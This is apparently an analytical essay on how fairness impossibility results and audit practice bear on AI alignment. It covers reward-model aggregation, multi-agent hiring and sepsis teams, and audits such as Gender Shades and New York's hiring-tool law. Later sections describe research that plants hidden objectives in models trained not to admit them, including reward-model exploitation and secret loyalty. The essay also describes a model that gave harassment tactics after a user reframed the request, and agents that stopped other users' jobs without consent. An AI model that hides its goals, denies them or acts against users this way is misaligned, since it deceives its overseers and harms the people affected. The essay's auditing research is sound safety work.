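1. Make everyone slightly happier, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so this seems no worse.
2. Replace this unequal population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone is slightly better off than the newcomers were. This also seems no worse, because so many people gain.
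3. Make everyone slightly happier again, but leave their lives barely worth living. This is plainly better.

It follows that a huge population of people with poor lives is better than the original one, which contradicts the starting judgement. No complete ranking of populations can respect all four judgements.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome. The systems could instead leave some comparisons undecided. At least two of the four judgements in the circle would have to stay open, because any three would settle the fourth. Alternatively, the systems could assign each judgement a probability of being wrong. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one of them has to be 25 per cent or more. In a circle of *n*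 judgements, at least one probability has to be 1/*n* or more.

This argument applies only to an objective that ranks all outcomes, including ones with different numbers of people in them, and the hiring agent doesn't decide how many people will exist. Eckersley replies that a system for rationing doctors' time already affects how long people live and whether they have children, which is a fair point about hospitals. A developer can also avoid the impossibility by giving up one of the judgements. Some philosophers accept that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of happy ones, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that view into a machine while people disagree about it.

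The paper ends with the conjectures that powerful agents certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will leave others alone unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture follows from the theorems, and the second is doubtful because an agent that can't decide between two goals may still want money and computing power, which would help with both.

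### Combining people's preferences

Training a reward model on many people's choices between pairs of answers combines their preferences, much as an election does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges the usual training methods by two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the reward model can express a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, training produces that ranking. The paper proves that the usual methods can fail both standards when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an answer's features.

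It seems odd that training could reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with an example that has only one voter. In a version with numbers, answers have two features, detail and politeness, and the voter gives detail a weight of 0.5 and politeness a weight of 1:

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Voter's score | Trained model's score |
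|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The voter prefers C to B. But training looks for the weights that best fit all three comparisons, and here their squares must add up to 1. A differs from B and C almost entirely in detail, so nearly all the weight goes to detail, and the model ranks B above C. The limit on the weights is artificial, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that disagreement between voters can have a similar effect, because training then penalises large differences in reward between answers that voters rank in opposite ways.

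The result depends on the training method. Ge and colleagues also describe a different rule that meets both standards. It gives each answer a point for every other answer it beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most points. A computer can do this in a reasonable time. So they found a fault in common methods and a way to fix it, not a proof that preferences can't be combined.

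Later work has tried to stay closer to ordinary training. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that certain more flexible reward models, including small neural networks of fixed width, can still reverse a unanimous preference. They also proved that, under suitable assumptions, linear models won't do this if the comparisons in the data are equally long and spread evenly in every direction. Real data won't meet that condition. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a training algorithm that breaks the two standards less often. Ge and colleagues stress that their own results are theoretical, so those results don't show how often the reward models in use go wrong.

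This research builds on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Ge and colleagues don't cite the fairness theorems, and their proofs don't involve base rates or error rates. But a fairness researcher might well question their choice of standards. If most raters enjoy jokes that demean a minority, majority consistency can require the reward model to favour those jokes.

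### Advice that an attacker can read

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system can help people with good intentions without also helping people with bad ones. In their example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to tell a user how to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed the tactics when the user instead claimed to expect such treatment and asked what to look out for.

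To find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid this, they describe games between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains, the other loses. Both have limited computing ability. An adviser with unlimited computing ability publishes advice that both can read and understand, but the adviser can't tell which of them is asking. The attacker can solve any problem that the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. Under these premises, any advice that enables the defender to work out the best strategy in every game also enables the attacker to do so in every game.

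A small game shows why. A guard watches one of two rooms each night, and a thief enters one. The thief gets jewels worth 3 from the first room or silver worth 1 from the second, but nothing if the guard is there. The guard does best by watching the jewels three nights out of four, which makes both rooms equally attractive to the thief. The thief does best by making both rooms equally worth guarding, which one equation shows means going for the jewels one night in four. With thousands of rooms, the hard part is finding which ones are worth trying to rob. The thief can identify them from the guard's best strategy and then only has to solve linear equations.

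The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can work out, which differs from what the defender loses. A guard who follows the advice loses 0.75 a night on average, even if the thief has read the whole plan, and gives up only the chance to benefit from the thief's mistakes. Public advice is more dangerous to people who never see it, such as a coworker who doesn't know that anyone is asking about them.

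Covering every game is also a very strong demand, and an adviser that meets a weaker one may do well. In another of their models, the adviser knows a fact that the players don't. One game has four equally likely situations, and this knowledge helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the adviser always announces the situation, the defender's average payoff stays at 0.5. If it announces the situation only when that helps the defender, the payoff rises to 0.75.

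Mattsson and colleagues use their theorem to identify which requirement a developer could relax. Developers might limit how precise the advice is, though customers would dislike that. They might also find out who is asking, and some already release their most powerful models initially only to approved users.

The paper doesn't cite the fairness theorems either, but one of them carries over directly to alignment when a developer screens users, because the developer is again predicting how people will behave. Suppose attackers make up 2 per cent of users in one country and 1 per cent in another. In both countries the screen catches 80 per cent of attackers, and half the people it blocks are attackers. By Chouldechova's equation, it blocks 1.6 per cent of honest users in the first country and 0.8 per cent in the second.

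### What the theorems leave open

Großmann cites all three alignment results to argue that alignment is poorly defined and can't be solved in general, but omits some of their qualifications. Großmann reports that standard ways of combining preferences can violate basic axioms, but not that Ge and colleagues found a rule that satisfies those axioms. Großmann also summarizes Mattsson and colleagues as showing that any advice that fully helps a benign user also helps a malicious one. The summary leaves out the condition that one player's gain is the other's loss, and the fact that in some games selective advice helps only the defender.

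Großmann is more careful about the general point, and accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and that a worst-case result doesn't make every system hard to check. Großmann argues that worst cases are the right test for anyone who promises a general guarantee. That is correct, and it counts against a company that calls its model safe for every user in every setting. It matters much less for a firm that wants its hiring agent to stop overstating salaries. The firm has to count how often the agent overstates them and decide how often is too often, and none of these theorems affects the count.

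## Whether fair or aligned parts make a fair or aligned system

Counting how often the hiring agent overstates salaries tests one part of its work. Testing every part this way would not be enough to show that the whole is fair, because fair components can combine into an unfair system, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition*. In 2026, alignment researchers found that teams of AI agents often do worse than a single agent running the same model, which looks like the same problem.

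### Fair parts in an unfair whole

In the simplest case, applicants go through one screen after another and the impact ratios multiply. Two screens that each have a ratio of 0.85 both meet the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.72, which fails it.

Even ratios of exactly 1 on each screen don't guarantee a combined ratio of 1 if testers test each screen separately on all the applicants. Suppose each of two screens passes half the men and half the women. If both screens pass the same men, half the men get through both. If the two results are unrelated among women, only a quarter of the women do, and the combined ratio is 0.5.

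Dwork and Ilvento mostly work with individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given task have similar chances. Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose an employer and a grocery service compete for the space, and the grocery service wins whenever both bid. Two visitors are equally suited to the job, so the employer bids for each with probability 0.8. The grocery service bids for the first, a new parent, with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.1, because new parents order more groceries. Both advertisers bid fairly for their own purposes, but the new parent sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the other visitor sees it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

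The employer might notice that it reaches too few women and bid more for all of them. That could equalise the averages for men and women but still miss mothers. The employer may not be allowed to ask who is a mother. Dwork and Ilvento suggest choosing the advertiser by lottery before either bids. If each has an even chance, both visitors see the job advertisement with probability 0.4, though the page will sometimes show no advertisement.

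Parts that look unfair can form a fair system, for instance when one screening step passes too few women and the next passes too few men. A bad result for one part therefore doesn't prove that the system is unfair.

### Systems that shape their own data

A system's past decisions can also affect its later ones. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer who covers two districts. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

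Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to the first district and 11 per cent of visits to the second. In the long run, nearly all patrols go to the second. If the rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the early records, so the model's predictions never come to reflect that the districts are alike. This happens even though the officer finds crime at its true rate wherever the patrol goes.

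In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, allocating patrols by true crime rates would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to the district with more crime, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error without removing it. The remedy is to discard records of crimes that police discover, in proportion to how often they visit. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in a district, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there. Ensign and colleagues warn that this remedy may fail if the records don't follow the true crime rates.

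Employers have a similar problem because they only learn how well the people they hire perform. A firm could give extra weight to results from the kinds of candidate its agent seldom picks, but this can't help with the kinds the agent never picks.

A prediction can also change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 10 per cent plus half of the bank's prediction. If the bank predicts 10 per cent, 15 per cent of borrowers default. If it retrains its model and predicts 15 per cent, 17.5 per cent default, and with further retraining the prediction settles at 20 per cent. An auditor would then find that the prediction exactly matches the default rate, even though the prediction causes half of the defaults.

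Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. They proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the data change only slightly when the model changes and the measure of error is well behaved. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.

Großmann applies the idea to alignment. If people who use AI every day grow more willing to let it act for them, they will later judge it by a standard that it helped to create. This is plausible, but Großmann doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

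### One model at many firms

Because a job applicant usually needs only one offer, the chance of getting at least one is what matters. Dwork and Ilvento make this point about college admissions. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is 1 minus the product of the individual chances of rejection.

Suppose ten firms each accept 20 per cent of the men who apply and 16 per cent of the women, and everyone applies to all ten. If the firms decide independently, 89 per cent of men and 83 per cent of women get at least one offer, a ratio of 0.92. If all ten use the same model with the same instructions, and it always gives the same answer, they accept the same people, so only 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women get an offer. The ratio is then 0.8, the same as at each firm. Nobody could detect the difference by auditing one firm, because each firm's figures are identical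 in the two cases.

Real firms would fall somewhere in between, because they write different requirements and language models sometimes change their answers on borderline applications. But two experiments suggest that agents running on one model tend to act alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning pushed agents towards the same, more crowded road. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but no agent did.

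The second experiment, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), put agents in groups of nine whose requests determined how many of eight jobs got done. With the model Sol, groups completed 6 jobs on average. When every agent in a group also saw the same number in its prompt, the average fell to 5.12, but when each saw a different number, it rose to 7.25. The agents asked for one of the resources almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. The groups whose agents saw different numbers did better only because the requests were distributed differently across groups. Neither experiment involved job applications, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often firms reject the same people.

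### Debates among biased agents

Agents that talk to each other can change one another's answers, which the components in Dwork and Ilvento's proofs never do. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on financial predictions in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. They built 20 systems, each made of three different language models. Twelve systems predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, using 488 records, and eight predicted credit risk, using 763. The models debated for up to five rounds, usually until all three agreed. One measure of bias was the gap in a system's accuracy between men and women.

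In one system tested on the income data, the three models had gaps of 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 percentage points on their own, but after debate the gap was 13.3 or 13.6, depending on the format. In another, debate reduced the gap below that of every member. When each system was compared with each of its members, the median change in the gap was a fall of 3 per cent on the income data and 8 per cent on the credit data. In the worst 5 per cent of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38 per cent on the income data and 45 per cent on the credit data.

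Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a system's bias from its members, but the first example is weak evidence for this. Even if half of the 488 people were women, misjudging only about five more of them would have widened the gap that much. The prompts also required models to give reasons in a debate but to answer without them when working alone, so some of the change may come from the reasoning. The advice to test the assembled system is still sound, because the results moved in both directions.

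Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted bias by secretly telling some agents to favour male or female students in borderline cases when predicting who would fail a course. They measured the effect as the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate plus the rise in the other group's. In their largest system, one agent explains patterns in the data, another makes a prediction, and a conventional statistical model makes a separate prediction. If the two predictions agree, the system uses the statistical model's answer. Otherwise, a judge agent decides.

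When Gemini 3 predicted students' maths results, biasing only the explainer in favour of female students shifted the outcome by 10.3 points, biasing only the predictor shifted it by 7.7, and biasing only the judge shifted it by 0.8. Biasing all three together shifted it by 36.6 points, nearly twice the 18.8-point sum of the separate shifts. This is partly because a biased predictor disagrees with the statistical model more often, which sends more cases to the judge, and that matters most when the judge is biased too.

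Wu and colleagues present this kind of amplification as general, but in the same test it appeared in only two of their five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the separate effects added up to 18.4 points, but the joint effect was 9. For three of the models, the system in which every agent was biased also shifted the outcome much less than a single biased agent working without the statistical model. Whether a system amplifies or suppresses bias therefore depends partly on what it is compared with.

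Evidence of this kind is still scarce. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif, 2026) screened 350 papers and kept 18, few of which used measures designed for groups of agents.

### Negotiated fairness and Arrow's theorem

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, argue that fairness is a property of the negotiation between agents, not of any single agent. In each of 600 simulated debates, two agents spent three rounds dividing scarce hospital resources, such as three intensive-care beds, among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical theory, such as helping the worst-off patient first. The other either had no such guidance or was told to favour certain demographic groups over medical need.

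The paper reports that the agents' joint allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither would have reached alone. But each agent submitted its own final plan, and the published scores rate the two plans separately. When the first agent prioritised the worst-off patient and the second was biased, the first agent's plans met on average 59 per cent of the needs of the patient who got least, while the biased agent's plans met 6 per cent. A hospital has to carry out one plan, and how much care that patient gets depends heavily on which plan it is.

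The appeal to Arrow's theorem doesn't hold either. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to a third, and avoid giving one person all the power. Chaki and colleagues test none of these conditions, and their agents propose plans instead of ranking them. The theorem also doesn't rule out a fair result in a particular case. And it assumes that one person's gain can't be compared with another's, whereas the study's scores compare gains across people. A hospital that accepts such comparisons can rank plans by total benefit, and the theorem then doesn't apply.

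No plan satisfied every theory simply because different theories favour different plans. The agents also didn't reliably follow their theories. Those told to maximise total benefit scored 5.17 on expected survival, lower than the 5.54 scored by those told to give priority to disadvantaged patients.

### Teams of aligned agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent while discharging everyone else would cost $1,445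 per patient.

Teams of agents wrote sepsis-detection programs that missed more patients to save money than a single agent's programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for a single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its model is, or from how the team behaves on another task.

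Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the analysis controlled for these three behaviours. The analysis may overstate how much the behaviours explain, because the AI model that labelled them had already seen how each run turned out, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap consistently for only one model.

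Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

Srinivasan's teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 30 per cent for separate agents that could message each other. Larger teams were also more passive. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of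 sixteen.

In another setting, personal assistants arranged a meal or trip for a group in which one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view when ordering only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent in a plain rerun. In a clinic setting, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, above the 84 per cent achieved by a single agent without those instructions. Separate agents can therefore do well, but each setting needed a different fix.

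The computing budget also shows how a high total can hide unfairness. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, and the group usually scored higher when they did. A measure of total value would reward this even though some users lost work.

### Whether alignment composes

Großmann concludes from Srinivasan's earlier work and similar studies that alignment doesn't compose, meaning that aligned models don't necessarily form an aligned group. If developers rely on a model's alignment to justify deploying it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If people need to test the group separately, the alignment of each model hasn't guaranteed the alignment of the group. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions, so someone has to establish alignment again at each level.

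Großmann concedes that none of the studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. This is a serious gap, because Dwork and Ilvento could prove their result only by defining a fair component exactly, and alignment has no such definition. If an aligned agent is one that does its assigned job, Srinivasan's programmers were aligned and their team was not. If an aligned agent must also speak up when it sees patients left untreated, many of the programmers were misaligned from the start. On either definition, tests of single agents didn't reveal how the teams would behave.

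Dwork and Ilvento had given the same warning about fairness eight years earlier. Their theorem establishes that bad combinations exist, but not which teams will fail or how badly. Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues cite it. Srinivasan and colleagues drew on a 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies and on research into the *Challenger* disaster.

Most of the causes also differ. In the proofs, every component behaves as it would alone, and the unfairness comes from how fixed decisions combine. The agents in the sepsis teams behaved differently because they had colleagues, and the personal assistants failed partly because they ordered before reading their messages. A lottery between advertisers wouldn't help with either problem. The fairness result fits better where agents act alike because they share a model, or where a biased judge settles the cases that a biased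 predictor has put in dispute.

A firm can find out which kind of problem it has by running each part of its hiring system alone on the same applicants, combining the decisions on paper, and comparing the result with what the assembled system does. If the decisions combined on paper already have an impact ratio of 0.72, the firm has to change the screens or how it combines them. If the ratio is low only when the agents work together, the firm should look at the messages they exchange and which of them is responsible for the final list.

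## What audits of algorithms teach about auditing agents

A firm that tests its own hiring agent can withhold a bad result, and outsiders can't check a good one. Fairness researchers have therefore put a lot of work into audits by people other than a system's makers. Some of these audits changed products within months, while others produced little besides paperwork. Both kinds used simple statistics. Their effects differed mostly because of who chose the system to examine, who hired the auditor and what followed a bad result.

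### An audit that changed products

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ sold software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested all three products. About 80 and 86 per cent of the people in two common collections of test photographs had lighter skin, so they built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type.

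*Gender Shades* reports that the products misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Their overall accuracy was 88 to 94 per cent, which a seller could have presented as good enough for the market. Poor photographs can't fully explain the difference between the groups, because the pattern was similar in the South African portraits alone, which were sharp and evenly lit.

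Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from two companies that the first audit hadn't covered, Kairos and Amazon:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
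| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies also made fewer errors overall, so they didn't have to give up accuracy to narrow the gap.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public. In February 2018 they published it with the names. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, and the other two companies released theirs after about 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once put pressure on all of them, because none wanted to be the one that hadn't fixed the problem.

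The comparison with Kairos and Amazon is only suggestive, because nobody ran the test on their products in 2017, so they may have improved too. Better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

The follow-up also shows why it matters who does the measuring. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. It reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found.

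The audit's effect was also narrow. Fewer people are harmed when software guesses their sex wrongly than when it leads the police to mistake them for somebody else. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, examined 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

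*Gender Shades* was also an easy audit in some respects. Anyone could buy access to the products, the auditors could check the answer for each photograph, and the software did only one thing. The hiring agent is harder to audit because it does many things and the firm that runs it doesn't sell access to outsiders.

### New York's audit law

New York City tried to make audits routine. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

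The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers may use the scores very differently. Suppose the tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, with 130 men and 70 women, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.54.

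In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Nobody can tell how many of the employers without a report are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers use identical software, the law may cover only one, depending on how each describes its own hiring. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not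 those that break the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers published may be poor evidence about the tools in use. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in those audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers on a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

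For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. Of the 116 they collected, 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in that group, so this result conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to. Their collection is also larger and extends a year later.

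They also found that some of the audits' figures meant very little. One auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. In 83 per cent of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants.

Missing data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and another 60 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio of women's pass rate to men's leaves out those 60 and is 1. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, it passed 50 of 160 women, and the ratio is about 0.63. If it passed all 60, the ratio is 1.38. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these extremes for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They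 accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The city did little about this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the main findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits; the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper advises employers on this law, so it gains when they worry about it, but DCWP itself agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's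 recommendations.

### Why the law achieved so little

Much of the trouble starts with the employer's right to decide whether the law covers it. The firm with the hiring agent could argue that the agent only suggests names and that the manager makes the choice. The manager does choose among the five people on the final list, but never sees the accountants the agent dropped, so the agent alone decided their cases. The firm could also argue that somebody who never applied isn't a candidate. Wright and colleagues would close most of these loopholes by covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

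The employer also picks the auditor. The law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the outcome, but the employer still pays the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year. Gerchick and colleagues mention one auditor that marks tools as having "passed" various standards, and they found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Employers might leave failed audits unpublished, so this doesn't prove that the auditor is lenient.

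Finally, Local Law 144 requires no particular result, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. But the published figure can help a rejected applicant who sues under other discrimination laws. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. The federal government has since pulled back from such cases, but applicants can still sue. An employer with a low ratio may therefore face less legal risk if it breaks the audit law and doesn't publish.

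*Gender Shades* had no pass mark either, and it could not punish anybody. It worked through publicity, as Local Law 144 was meant to. But Buolamwini and Gebru compared three competitors, whose customers could buy from somebody else. New York keeps no central register of audits, so nobody can easily compare employers, and people who need a job are in a poor position to turn one down over an impact ratio. The law did change some behaviour, as one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city.

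Audits with few consequences are common. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic works on audits from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that only some audits led to results such as a redesigned product, a recall or a ban. They divide an audit into four stages: finding out what harm to look for, stating the standard, measuring the system, and getting the results to people who can act on them. Local Law 144 specifies the measurement in detail but leaves the last stage mostly to job seekers.

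Regulators can do more because they can impose penalties. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the British privacy regulator's fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. It also repeats Birhane and colleagues' warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without being so.

### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors with more independence tend to have less access. Birhane and colleagues explain that auditors hired by a company can usually get information, but the company often selects and pays them. Auditors who weren't hired by anyone can choose their own targets, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this problem because anyone could buy the products they audited.

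How much access an audit needs is a matter of debate. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds, of which these are the main ones:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing ("black-box") | Send the system inputs and read its outputs | How it behaves on inputs nobody tried, and why |
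| Inside access ("white-box") | Examine the model's weights and activations, and retrain it | How the developer made it and how customers use it |
| Records ("outside-the-box") | Read training data, code, internal test results and details of use | How the finished system will behave in new cases |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to test the finished system from outside. It compares this to crash-testing a car. Reading the training data isn't a substitute, because models trained on the same data can behave very differently. Outside testing also protects trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on many systems.

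Cen and Alur accept that a crash test doesn't reveal what the manufacturer was thinking. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like". Its own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

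Casper and colleagues argue that a serious audit needs more than outside testing. Auditors who can only test a model from outside can't try every possible input, so they mainly find the failures they think to look for. They also can't tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one whose answers pass through a good filter. With access to the model's internals, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and briefly retrain the model to see whether it has harmful abilities it doesn't normally display. Because companies worry that auditors might leak the model, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on it without being able to copy it.

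The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur call outside testing a minimum and acknowledge that it often needs supplementing, but they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues would give auditors more access whenever the stakes warrant closer scrutiny. For the hiring agent, the records of its use matter most, because an auditor could send it hundreds of invented résumés or study its weights for a month and still not know how many women it screened out last year.

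Access also determines how much an auditor can conclude from a clean result, which Cen and Alur treat as a question about the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the agent overstates salaries. If the law presumes that the agent is honest until a test proves otherwise, the firm benefits from a small test, because an agent that overstates the salary in 10 per cent of runs has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without doing so. If the firm must instead show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, it needs 299 runs with no overstatements. Local Law 144 calls for "statistically significant" data but doesn't specify what the auditor should test or who bears the burden of proof.

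### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Unlike an auditor in New York, who knows which ratio to calculate, someone auditing a general-purpose model may not know what kind of fault to look for. Alignment researchers have therefore started to test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing who can find it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise of this kind by Marks and colleagues. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models and not to admit that it had this objective. Other teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. Several found it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it fits Casper and colleagues' view that outside testing isn't enough.

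In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on a larger scale, with an AI system as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Combining each behaviour with two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

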